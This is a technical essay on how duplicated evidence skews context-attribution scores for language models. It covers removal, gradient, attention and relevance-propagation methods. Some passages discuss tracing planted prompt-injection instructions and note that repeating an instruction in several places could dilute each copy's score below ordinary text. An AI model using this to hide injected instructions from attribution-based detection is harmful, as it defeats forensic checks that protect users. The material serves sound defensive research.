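A linear formula assumes that the effect of removing two sources is the sum of their separate effects. In the 98-sentence example, which asked about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The logits fell into four clusters, according to which of the two sentences remained, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also plotted predicted against actual logits for random examples from CNN DailyMail, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, using 256 ablations per example, and found the linear formula broadly faithful.

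When they used single words as sources on DROP, a reading dataset, the scores predicted the effects of random ablations less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. They also expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information.

They suggest a safeguard, which is to hold out a few ablations and check the formula's predictions on them. This check is weak in the case they worry about. With five copies, an ablation drops all of them with probability 1/32, so only 27% of sets of ten held-out ablations include one that does. In the other 73% of sets, the probability of the response barely moves, and a formula that gives every copy a weight of zero would predict it almost perfectly.

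### The weight of a copy under random removal

We can work out the weight that the linear formula gives to a copy when there is no penalty and the number of ablations is very large. Because each source stays or goes independently, the weight of source i is the average of v when i stays minus the average when i is missing. If a given copy stays, v is always 1. If it is missing, v is 0 only when the other k − 1 copies are missing too, which has probability 1/2^(k−1). The weight is therefore

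1 − (1 − 1/2^(k−1)) = 1/2^(k−1).

This is 0.5 for two copies, 0.25 for three and 0.0625 for five. It equals the copy's Banzhaf value, a score from the study of voting power that averages what a source adds to each subset of the other sources, weighting all subsets equally. The two are equal for any value function. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) explains that a player's Banzhaf value is its coefficient in the linear approximation of the game with the smallest squared error over all subsets. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, extend this to weighted approximations.

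| Copies | Leave-one-out, per copy | Shapley, per copy | Random removal, per copy | Random removal, total | Variation the linear formula explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 16% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1% |

The last column shows the fraction of the variance in v across random ablations that the best linear formula explains. With k copies, the total variance is (1/2^k)(1 − 1/2^k) and the linear terms contribute k/4^k, so the fraction is k/(2^k − 1). With five copies, it is 5/31, or about 16%.

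The total credit stays at 1 with two copies and falls with more. Han and colleagues prove that, in all games with diminishing returns, duplicating a player once leaves its total credit under the Banzhaf value unchanged. In their example with contributions of 3, 2 and 1, the total is 2 both before and after the first duplication, and their formula gives 1.5 after a second.

Copies also lower the rival source's score. If four websites carry the press release and one newspaper reports the same fact, each of the five substitutes scores 0.0625. The four copies of the press release still get 80% of the combined score, as with Shapley values, but the combined score is only 0.3125.

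Such small weights can change the ranking of sources. Suppose five sources state the answer, and a sixth adds a detail that raises v by 0.1 whether or not the others are present. The sixth source scores 0.1 under both methods. Each copy of the answer has a Shapley value of 0.2, which ranks it above the sixth source, but scores only 0.0625 under random removal, which ranks it below.

This matters for finding planted instructions, one of ContextCite's uses. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type, but the planted text appeared only once in each attack. If an attacker pasted the same instruction into five places and any one copy was enough for the attack to work, each copy would get one-sixteenth of the weight of a single instruction, and an ordinary sentence could rank above all five.

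### LIME and Kernel SHAP

The factor of one half comes from keeping each source with probability ½. If each source is kept with probability q instead, the weight of a copy is (1 − q)^(k−1), the probability that the other copies are all missing. For five copies, the weight is 0.0001 when q is 0.9 and 0.41 when q is 0.2. As q approaches 1, the weight of any repeated source approaches 0, its leave-one-out score. Averaging (1 − q)^(k−1) over all values of q from 0 to 1 gives 1/k, the Shapley value.

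LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, also fits a sparse linear formula to random ablations, but it gives more weight to ablations that resemble the original input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with equal weights for all ablations. As LIME's weighting shifts further toward ablations that remove few sources, its scores for duplicates get closer to leave-one-out scores.

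Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values. An ablation that keeps s of d sources gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The formula becomes infinite when s is 0 or d, so the fit has to match the empty and the full context exactly. In the duplicate example, this forces the scores to add up to 1, and by symmetry each copy gets 1/k.

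Kernel SHAP gives most of the remaining weight to very small and very large subsets. In a context of 42 sentences, the subsets that keep or drop one sentence get 24% of the remaining weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this weighting with ContextCite's and found that ContextCite's consistently identified sources whose removal lowered the probability more, particularly with few ablations. They didn't test contexts with repeated evidence separately, so Kernel SHAP might still do better on those.

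### How the penalty removes copies

The LASSO penalty further reduces weights that repetition has already made small. Suppose the fit minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With independent masks and many ablations, a positive weight w becomes w − 4λ, or 0 if w is below 4λ. The factor is 4 because each column of zeros and ones has a variance of ¼.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so the penalty lowers each weight by up to 0.04. If only one source states the answer, its weight falls from 1 to 0.96, a loss of 4%. With five copies, each weight falls from 0.0625 to 0.0225, a loss of 64%. With six, each weight before the penalty is 0.031, which is less than 0.04, so all six scores become zero.

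These figures use the idealised scale from 0 to 1, while ContextCite works with logits. If removing the last copy lowers the logit by 6, every weight starts out six times as large, and the scores reach zero at nine copies rather than six. The exact number also depends on how the software scales the data before fitting.

One of the paper's randomly chosen examples shows that small scores are hard to interpret. Asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B correctly answered the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring source came from the opening of his Wikipedia article, which describes him as the first Liberal premier of New South Wales. It scored 0.0391, compared with 1.82 for the top source in an example from Hotpot QA, and the third-highest score in the article was zero. The score may be low because the model knew Askin's party from training. But the article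 also links him to the Liberals elsewhere, so repetition could have lowered the score too, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### Why repeated runs disagree

So far we have assumed an unlimited number of ablations. With five copies and 32 ablations, about 36% of runs never drop all the copies together, 37% do so exactly once, and 26% do so at least twice.

Suppose we estimate a copy's weight as the average of v when the copy stays minus the average when it is missing, with 16 ablations on each side. The correct weight is 1/16. A run gives 0 if the fact is missing in none of its ablations, 1/16 if it is missing in one, and 1/8 if it is missing in two. If we run the method twice on the same context, there is a 46% chance that exactly one run includes an ablation where the fact is missing. That run gives the copies a positive weight, and the other gives them zero.

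Even when a run includes one informative ablation, it isn't enough to identify which sources are the copies. In a context of 42 sentences, about half of the 37 irrelevant ones will also be missing from that ablation. Each of them looks as responsible as the copies, with an estimated weight of roughly 1/16. LASSO then gives more weight to whichever of the 23 or so missing sentences happen to fit slightly better, and these can change with a new set of random masks.

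More ablations make a copy's weight easier to distinguish from sampling error. The ratio of the weight to its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) is about √(n/2^k), where n is the number of ablations and n/2^k is the expected number with every copy missing. For five copies, the ratio is 1 with 32 ablations and 3 with 288. For ten copies, reaching 3 takes more than 9,000. The sparse-regression theorem doesn't remove the need for so many ablations, because it assumes a nearly linear relationship, and with five copies the linear formula leaves 84% of the variation unexplained.

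Keeping fewer sources in each ablation also reduces the error. If each source stays with probability 0.2, all five copies are missing in 33% of ablations. But two sources that work only together are then both present in only 4% of ablations, instead of 25%, which makes their effect harder to measure.

Neither a larger sample nor a fixed random seed changes what the method estimates. Even with unlimited ablations at a keep rate of ½, each of five copies scores 0.0625 rather than 0.2 or 1. Deleting one of two copies raises the other's score from 0.5 to 1, even if the response stays the same.

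Wang and Jia studied a different source of disagreement, noise in the value function. They scored CIFAR-10 images by their effect on a neural network's accuracy, which varied because training was random. Across five runs, the average rank correlation between scores was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values. They proved that the Banzhaf value tolerates more noise than any other score in a broad family that includes leave-one-out and Shapley values.

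The proof doesn't cover redundant sources, though, because it applies only to pairs of sources that differ by some minimum amount at every subset size. A copy and an irrelevant sentence fail this condition. When all the other sources are present, the other copies supply the answer, so neither adds anything. Context attribution also involves less noise, because computing the probability of a fixed response requires no random training. Most of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from the choice of ablations.

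### Random masks and logged prompts

Copies get low weights because of how v depends on which sources are present, not because of collinearity, which makes regression coefficients unreliable when the columns of data rise and fall together. Each column in ContextCite's regression records only whether a source was present, and independent coin flips decide that. Two identical sentences therefore have different columns, and any correlation between those columns is due to chance.

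Collinearity is a problem when someone fits a regression to logged prompts instead of running ablations. Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts, "Be concise" and "Use bullet points" each appear in half of them, and the correlation between the two is 0.95. Only 25 prompts contain one instruction without the other, and the regression has to rely on those 25 to separate the two effects.

For two columns with correlation r, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated columns. At r = 0.95 this factor is 10.3, so the standard error is about 3.2 times as large. At r = 0.99 the factor is 50. The sum of the two coefficients remains well estimated, because nearly all prompts contain both instructions or neither. With a LASSO penalty, the regression may keep one instruction and drop the other purely by chance.

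Using ten times as many prompts would compensate for the larger variance, and randomly assigning the instructions would remove the problem. Neither change would raise the weight of a source that another source can replace.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, avoided collinearity between examples by running every combination. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=" after an optional instruction and any subset of ten worked sums, five correct and five incorrect. With seven possible instructions or none, this made 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts per model. For each prompt, they divided the probability of "5" by the probability of "5" given the question alone. They then fitted a regression with one coefficient for each of the 17 components.

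The regression coefficients had a correlation of 0.969 with Shapley values for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS, which Lauziere and colleagues take as validation of the regression. But a high correlation doesn't show that the two methods give scores of similar size. If each of five copies had a Shapley value of 0.2 and a regression weight of 0.0625, and irrelevant sources scored 0 on both, the correlation would be exactly 1.

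The linear regressions explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Part of the rest came from incorrect sums that partly replaced one another. Lauziere and colleagues also fitted models with extra terms for pairs and larger groups of sums. Among the selected pairs of incorrect sums, 11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS had a positive term, which means that each sum did less harm when the other was present. Correlated columns can't explain this, because each pair appeared together exactly as often as chance would predict.

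## What happens to gradients and attention weights when evidence repeats?

Unlike removal methods, gradient and attention methods score sources from the model's internal state, often in a single run. They are fast, but they don't measure how the model behaves when a source is missing. When evidence repeats, a source can matter a great deal even though changing it slightly, with the other sources present, has almost no effect on the output.

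### Three gradient scores

One backward pass gives the gradient for every token, with one number for each component of the token's embedding. Gradient methods differ in how they turn these numbers into a single score per token.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, so it is never negative and measures how sensitive the output is to the token. Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. It estimates how much the output would change if the embedding were replaced with zeros, assuming the output changes linearly between the two.

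Integrated gradients drops that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, such as all-zero embeddings for text, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. They average the gradient along the line and multiply by the distance travelled:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, integrated gradients approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which resembles the efficiency condition for Shapley values.

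### When the output reaches its ceiling

To see what repetition does to these scores, let one number stand for each source, with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

This function has the same values as the two-copy example, but it is also defined when sources are partly present. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as the flattening of the model's output around the input.

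With both copies present, x₁ + x₂ is 2, but the output is capped at 1 for any sum above 1. A tiny change to either copy doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore also 0, like the leave-one-out score.

A gradient can also be 0 when the leave-one-out score is not. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single input, f(x) = min(1, x) at x = 2. The gradient is 0 because the output is flat there, but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. A zero gradient can therefore mean that another source could replace this one, or that this one alone supplies more than enough evidence.

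Gradients can also change abruptly near the output's ceiling. At x = (0.49, 0.50), the output is 0.99 and both gradients are 1, so the gradient-times-input scores are 0.49 and 0.50. At (0.51, 0.50), the output is only 0.01 higher, at 1, but both scores are 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this jump. Its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both inputs together. The gradient for each input is 1 until both reach ½, where the output reaches its ceiling, and 0 after that, so each copy gets ½. With k copies, the output reaches the ceiling after 1/k of the path, so each copy gets 1/k, the same as its Shapley value. At (0.51, 0.50), the scores are 0.505 and 0.495.

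DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced with their example, also gives each copy ½. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, then passes the differences back to the inputs. Because it uses the whole difference rather than the local slope, an input can still get a nonzero score where the output is flat.

More copies make integrated gradients harder to compute accurately. With ten copies, all the useful gradient lies in the first tenth of the path, so only two of 20 evenly spaced points fall there. The gradients along the rest of the path are exactly 0 in this function, but in a real network they could be small and erratic, and their sum could distort the scores.

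The equal split also depends on how the model combines partly present copies. The function max(x₁, x₂) matches the duplicate example just as well when each source is either present or absent. But suppose one copy is slightly stronger, with x = (1, 0.99). The first input is larger along the whole path, so integrated gradients assigns it a credit of 1 and the second copy 0. If a small rewording swaps the two strengths, all the credit moves to the other copy. The Shapley values would only change from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. Ablation can't show which of the two functions is closer to a given model, because it tests each source only as fully present or fully absent.

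### The output scale

Real probabilities level off gradually instead of hitting a hard ceiling. Suppose the logit of the answer is 4(x₁ + x₂) − 2. The answer then has probability 0.119 with neither copy, 0.881 with one, and 0.998 with both. The table gives the score of one copy on three scales, with integrated gradients starting from zero.

| Score of one copy | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
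|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, when it is the only copy | 0.42 | 0.48 | 4 |
| Gradient, when both are present | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, when it is the only copy | 0.76 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out, when both are present | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, when both are present | 0.44 | 1.06 | 4 |

Adding the second copy divides the gradient of the log-probability by about 48. The leave-one-out score, also measured in log-probability, falls only 16-fold, from 2.00 to 0.12. On the logit scale, neither score changes, because each copy multiplies the odds of the answer by about 55 whether or not the other is present.

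The choice of scale therefore matters for removal methods too. AttriBoT uses log-probabilities, so its scores would show that these copies are largely redundant. ContextCite fits logits, so it would give each copy a weight of 4 (before the LASSO penalty), which shows no redundancy. Both results would be correct, because the second copy greatly increases the odds of the answer, but the answer was already likely, so its probability has little room to rise.

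Comparing a copy's leave-one-out scores in log-probability and in logits can help show whether a low score comes from a ceiling on the probability or from overlapping evidence. If the score is tiny in log-probability but large in logits, the ceiling explains most of the difference. If both scores are tiny compared with the effect of removing every copy, the second copy adds little evidence. This was true of the near-duplicate passages in the leave-one-out example, because their scores made up only 6% of the pair's contribution even in logits.

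For a single-token response, changing the scale from logit to log-probability doesn't change how gradient methods rank the sources. The gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor shrinks every source's gradient by the same proportion. Only saturation inside the network, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example, can shrink one source's gradient without shrinking the others.

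For longer responses, the scale can change how sources rank. Suppose the model gives the token "ten" a probability of 0.998, because two passages state the hour, and the opening word a probability of 0.6, because the sentence could have started in several ways. The scale factors are about 0.0025 for "ten" and 0.4 for the opening word, so the opening word gets about 160 times as much weight in the gradient of the summed log-probability. A source that affects the phrasing could then score higher than either passage that states the hour.

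"Logit" also means the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts all the raw scores into probabilities. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) propose a gradient method that explains this raw score. A token's raw score can rise without the token becoming more likely, if the raw scores of rival tokens rise as well. Two gradient methods described as explaining "the logit" may therefore explain different quantities.

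### How attention spreads over copies

Attention weights also have an upper limit, because they must add up to 1. A language model has many attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens. A head computes a positive number for each token and divides it by the total to get that token's weight. It then multiplies each token's value vector, which carries the information the head collects, by the token's weight and adds up the results.

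Suppose that each copy of the answer has a weight of 20 before normalization, and the rest of the context has a total of 10. One copy gets 20/30, or 0.67, of the attention. Two copies get 20/50, or 0.40, each, and four get 20/90, or 0.22, each. The copies' combined share rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and then to 0.89. If the copies have the same value vector, the head passes on more of the answer with four copies than with one, although each copy's weight is a third as large. A low weight on one copy is therefore no evidence that the answer had little influence.

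Removing one of two copies raises the other's attention weight from 0.40 to 0.67. The answer's total share of attention falls only from 0.80 to 0.67, so the copy has a small leave-one-out effect. Huang and Chan distinguish this kind of test, in which the model recomputes its attention after the removal, from one that keeps the original attention weights. In the second kind, erasing one copy's value vector leaves the other at 0.40, so the answer's share falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The same copy looks three times as important because the other copy's weight can't rise to compensate.

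Within one head, adding copies doesn't change the ranking, because all the weights have the same divisor. But averaging over heads, as many methods do, can change it. Suppose a second head gives half its attention to an irrelevant passage and none to the copies, while the first head gives that passage none. A single copy averages 0.33 across the two heads, and the irrelevant passage averages 0.25. With two copies, each averages 0.20 and ranks below the irrelevant passage.

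Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, call the spreading of attention over several sufficient texts attention dispersion. They prove an upper bound on the attention weight of any of m important tokens. An attention head uses the tokens' key vectors to compute these weights, and the bound depends on how much those vectors differ. If they are identical, the bound is 1/m. If they differ, the bound is weaker, and for a fixed amount of variation it approaches 1 as m becomes very large. The proof therefore applies most clearly to near-identical text.

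They also measured dispersion on HotpotQA questions. They inserted texts that each supported the same wrong answer and removed one ordinary text for each, so the context stayed the same length. The largest attention weight on the inserted texts, averaged over layers and questions, fell consistently as they inserted more.

AttnTrace tries to correct for this by scoring random subsets of the context. By default, it samples 40% of the texts 30 times and averages the scores. A subset that includes only one of four copies gives that copy at least the 0.67 it would get alone. Sampling reduces dispersion but doesn't remove it, since with ten copies each subset would still contain about four. To reduce noise, AttnTrace also averages only the five highest token weights in each text. Wang and colleagues found that attention often concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and that the weights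 on the other tokens carry less information.

### A test with five copies

Wang and colleagues' main experiment contains a direct case of repetition, although they designed it to trace attacks. For three long-document datasets, they planted the same instruction, to give a particular wrong answer, at five random places in the context. They split the context into 100-word pieces, and each method picked the five it ranked as most responsible. For three question-answering datasets, each with 100 questions and 50 retrieved texts per question, they used five different texts that supported the same wrong answer, along with ordinary search results.

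The table shows the range of precision (the fraction of chosen pieces that came from the attacker) across the three datasets in each group. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Same instruction five times | Five texts, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
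| Average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Each text on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

Leave-one-out did poorly, as expected from its near-zero scores for copies. For the repeated instruction, scoring each text by the probability of the response given that text alone worked very well, since any one copy was enough to make the response likely. Average attention still identified most of the copies, so dispersion was a much smaller problem here than in the two-head example.

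The gradient method did little better than chance in five of the six datasets. Random choice would have a precision of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 in the long documents and at most 0.10 in the search results. Saturation could explain this, but Wang and colleagues blame noisy gradients, especially in long contexts. They didn't run the methods with a single planted copy, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

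AttnTrace's higher scores also don't show how much dispersion matters. When Wang and colleagues varied subset size on one dataset, precision and recall fell as the subsets approached the size of the full context. Smaller subsets contain fewer copies of the evidence but also less irrelevant text, and either difference could improve the scores.

The missing comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could keep the response and context length fixed, replace irrelevant passages with copies of the answer one at a time, and record the gradient scores on several output scales. No published test from 2026 seems to have done this. Sengupta and colleagues classify attention and gradient methods as neither stable nor aware of redundancy, but their reasons are conceptual.

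Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied a related problem by testing gradient scores for the internal components of transformers, the type of network that language models use, on two algorithmic tasks. Some early-layer components had high gradient scores but little effect when Ye removed them one at a time. Removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the single removals predicted. Compared with the single removals, the gradient scores were too high, whereas saturation would make them too low. Redundancy among components evidently doesn't always affect gradients the way the two-copy example suggests.

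In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which training documents taught a model a fact. They trained models on fictitious facts, so they knew the correct attributions, and found that redundant documents consistently made attribution worse. They also found that the evidence was in a small part of each document, and that averaging scores over the whole document diluted it. AttnTrace addresses a similar problem in the context by averaging over only the top five tokens.

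### How much score goes to irrelevant text?

Noise in the scores matters more when repetition has made a source's score small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, measured this noise for seven existing methods. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the answer was right, they calculated the share of the total score that went to the system instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. They varied the amount of irrelevant text and the position of the sentence, but not the number of copies.

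These results are for LLaMA-2-7B. The last two columns are calculated from the shares and compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens, and AT2 weights each attention head by an importance learned from other examples. ABO is the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 4,000 tokens | Score ratio, 1,000 tokens | Score ratio, 4,000 tokens |
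|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution errors get worse as the context grows. The shares fall for every method, but part of the drop is inevitable because the relevant text makes up a smaller fraction of a longer prompt. The score ratios, which remove most of that effect, fell for the two gradient methods but rose slightly for TokenSHAP and AT2. On Mistral-7B, even the gradient norm's ratio rose slightly, from 1.5 at 1,000 tokens to 1.6 at 10,000.

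The ratios are still low enough to be a concern for gradient-based attribution. With the answer stated once in a 4,000-token context, LLaMA-2's relevant tokens scored only about 20% higher than irrelevant ones by gradient norm, and lower than irrelevant ones by gradient times input. If internal saturation also shrank the gradients of repeated statements, those gradients could easily fall below the noise.

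Attention bias optimization (ABO) adds an adjustable number to the attention each token receives. It searches for the adjustments that make the response most likely, with a penalty that favours raising attention on only a few tokens, and uses those adjustments as scores. Zhang and colleagues say the results can vary between runs, but they didn't test ABO on repeated statements. Since one copy may be enough to make the response likely, the penalty could lead ABO to raise attention on one copy and not the others, much as LASSO can keep one of two nearly identical columns of data and drop the other.

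### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output score back layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules amount to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability. Those rules therefore also give 0 to both copies in the saturation example. Newer versions of LRP have special rules for attention.

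The attribution method AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero.

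They also compared the scores with leave-one-out on BERT-base, a small language model they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. SST contains short reviews and IMDB longer ones. CP-LRP is a simpler version of the method that treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance back only through the value vectors. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together.

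| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

AttnLRP's rule for attention relies on the local slope. You et al. point out that when a head gives several tokens large but similar scores, its attention looks flat and the slope differs little between them, even if removing one would have a large effect. They say this partly explains AttnLRP's weaker result on SST. They suggest that CP-LRP's advantage is smaller on IMDB because its longer reviews have more correlated features, but they didn't test this.

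Attention rollout also did poorly on a larger model. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) put 350 questions to Llama 3.1-8B and measured how highly each method ranked the words of the answer in the passage. Random scores got 0.113, attention rollout got 0.147, and AttnLRP got 0.565.

When evidence repeats, integrated gradients and leave-one-out should disagree. In the saturation example, integrated gradients gives each copy ½ and leave-one-out gives each 0, so a low correlation between them isn't always a fault. But You et al. also removed words in order of their scores, starting either with the highest or with the lowest, and compared the effects. On IMDB, integrated gradients did worse than an uninformative ranking would, because removing its lowest-scoring words first did more damage than removing its highest-scoring ones first. Redundancy alone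 is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results.

CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on average, but that doesn't mean it would match leave-one-out on copies. It treats attention weights as fixed, so in the attention head with two copies, it would pass back relevance in proportion to their weights, 0.40 each. Removing one copy lowers the answer's share of attention by only 0.13, because the other copy's weight rises.

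## Why do scores move when passages are reordered or reworded?

Two perfect copies have equal scores under any exact method that depends only on v. Real passages differ slightly in wording and position, so one of them usually comes out ahead, and a small edit can reverse the order. For removal methods, we can work out which runs of the model decide the ranking. Let A and B be two sources, and let S be any set of the others. Subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives

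φ(A) − φ(B) = Σ weight(S) × [v(S with A) − v(S with B)],

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the S that contains every other source. Random removal at a keep rate of ½, without a penalty, weights every S equally.

The runs that keep both sources cancel out of this formula, leaving only runs that keep exactly one. Removal methods so rank two copies of a passage by how likely each makes the response when the other is removed. Suppose a model uses only the first copy when both are present, but uses the second just as well when the first is removed. The two copies tie, even though the model used only the first when it had both.

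When two sources have nearly equal scores, like the near-duplicates in the leave-one-out example, rounding errors or a new set of random ablations can reverse their ranking even if the text stays the same. Reordering or rewording passages can also reverse the ranking, because it may change the response, how much the model relies on each copy, or how the context is divided into sources. It may also produce ablated prompts that are unusual for the model.

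### Swapping two duplicates

Nematov and colleagues tested the effect of order with their questions about fictional places and people. Each question came with ten documents. The first two were near-duplicates that both answered the question, and the other eight didn't help. They put each question to Mistral-7B-Instruct twice, swapping the first two documents the second time. Whichever duplicate came first got the higher score, which they describe as a position bias.

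In their printed example, the model has to give the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. Document A describes it as "touching elbows while saying" a certain phrase, and document B as "the elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". The model answered in the words of whichever document came first. Because v is the probability of one exact string, the scores from the two orderings were for different responses.

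To see how much this can matter, suppose the two responses have the following log-probabilities, whichever document comes first. The numbers are invented.

| Sources kept | Response in A's words | Response in B's words |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | −1 |
| A only | −1 | −9 |
| B only | −9 | −1 |
| Neither | −25 | −25 |

When the response uses A's wording, A has a Shapley value of 16 and B has 8, and the values swap when it uses B's wording. Either document alone adds at least 16 by supplying the fact, so the two split that credit equally. The remaining 8 is for the wording and goes entirely to the document the model copied. Leave-one-out gives the copied document 8 and the other 0, so it credits only the wording.

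Both rankings are correct for the sentence they explain. But a reader who wants to know where the model got the fact could easily mistake the credit a document gets for its wording for evidence that the document mattered more.

Position probably affected the scores only through the response, because the model copied the wording of whichever duplicate came first. The duplicates were next to each other at the top of the context. If an ablation simply deletes documents, removing one duplicate leaves the other first in both orders. The runs that keep exactly one duplicate therefore use identical prompts in both orders, so by the formula above, the difference between the duplicates' exact scores can't change unless the response does.

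Nematov and colleagues' result for complementary documents doesn't fit, because they report the same bias even though the printed answer is identical in both orders. The printed answer may be a shortened version of the real response, since it names neither of the two functions the question asks about. Alternatively, the ablated prompts may have kept some trace of the original order, such as document numbers.

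Nematov and colleagues couldn't tell duplicates from complementary documents by their values alone. Idealised Shapley values don't separate them either, since each source gets ½ in both cases.

Order made no difference for documents that were meant to answer the question only when combined. In the printed example, the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A identifies her as Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary. All the methods gave B the higher score in both orders. B also scored much higher on average across the questions, on each of the three models tested.

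Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underestimate A. However, B also names the actor, and the response repeats much of B's sentence, so B alone may make the response fairly likely. If v is 0.2 with A alone, 0.7 with B alone and 1 with both, the Shapley values are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. In that case, each document raises v on its own, and the unequal scores are correct.

### Scoring the fact instead of the wording

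Scoring each token of the response separately can reduce the effect of wording. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley-style scores this way, using teacher forcing on the original response so that the same tokens are scored in every ablation. In the Blimpton example, credit for the tokens that identify the greeting should be split fairly evenly between the documents, while credit for the tokens that only set the phrasing should go mostly to the document they came from. Someone still has to decide which tokens carry the fact, and the two kinds overlap in a phrase such as "elbow-touch greeting".

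Another way is to compare the meanings of the responses. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) have the model generate a new response from each ablated context and measure how similar it is to the original. One of their measures compares embeddings of the two responses, and another estimates whether the original implies the new one. A good measure of meaning would give the two descriptions of the Blimpton greeting a high similarity score.

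Text-only measures also work when a provider doesn't return probabilities, but they require a new generation for every ablation. Some gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, so switching to one won't necessarily change the ranking.

### When position changes what the model reads

If the duplicates are far apart, reordering can change the scores even when the response is fixed. Suppose one copy is at the top of the context and another is at the bottom, with eight irrelevant passages between them. The response has probability 0.98 with both copies, 0.97 with only the top one, and 0.90 with only the bottom one. A copy's leave-one-out score is the drop in probability when it is deleted, so the top copy scores 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 and the bottom one scores 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Swapping the copies swaps their scores. Whichever copy is on top gets eight times the score of the other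 because the response is seven percentage points more likely with a single copy at the top than with one at the bottom.

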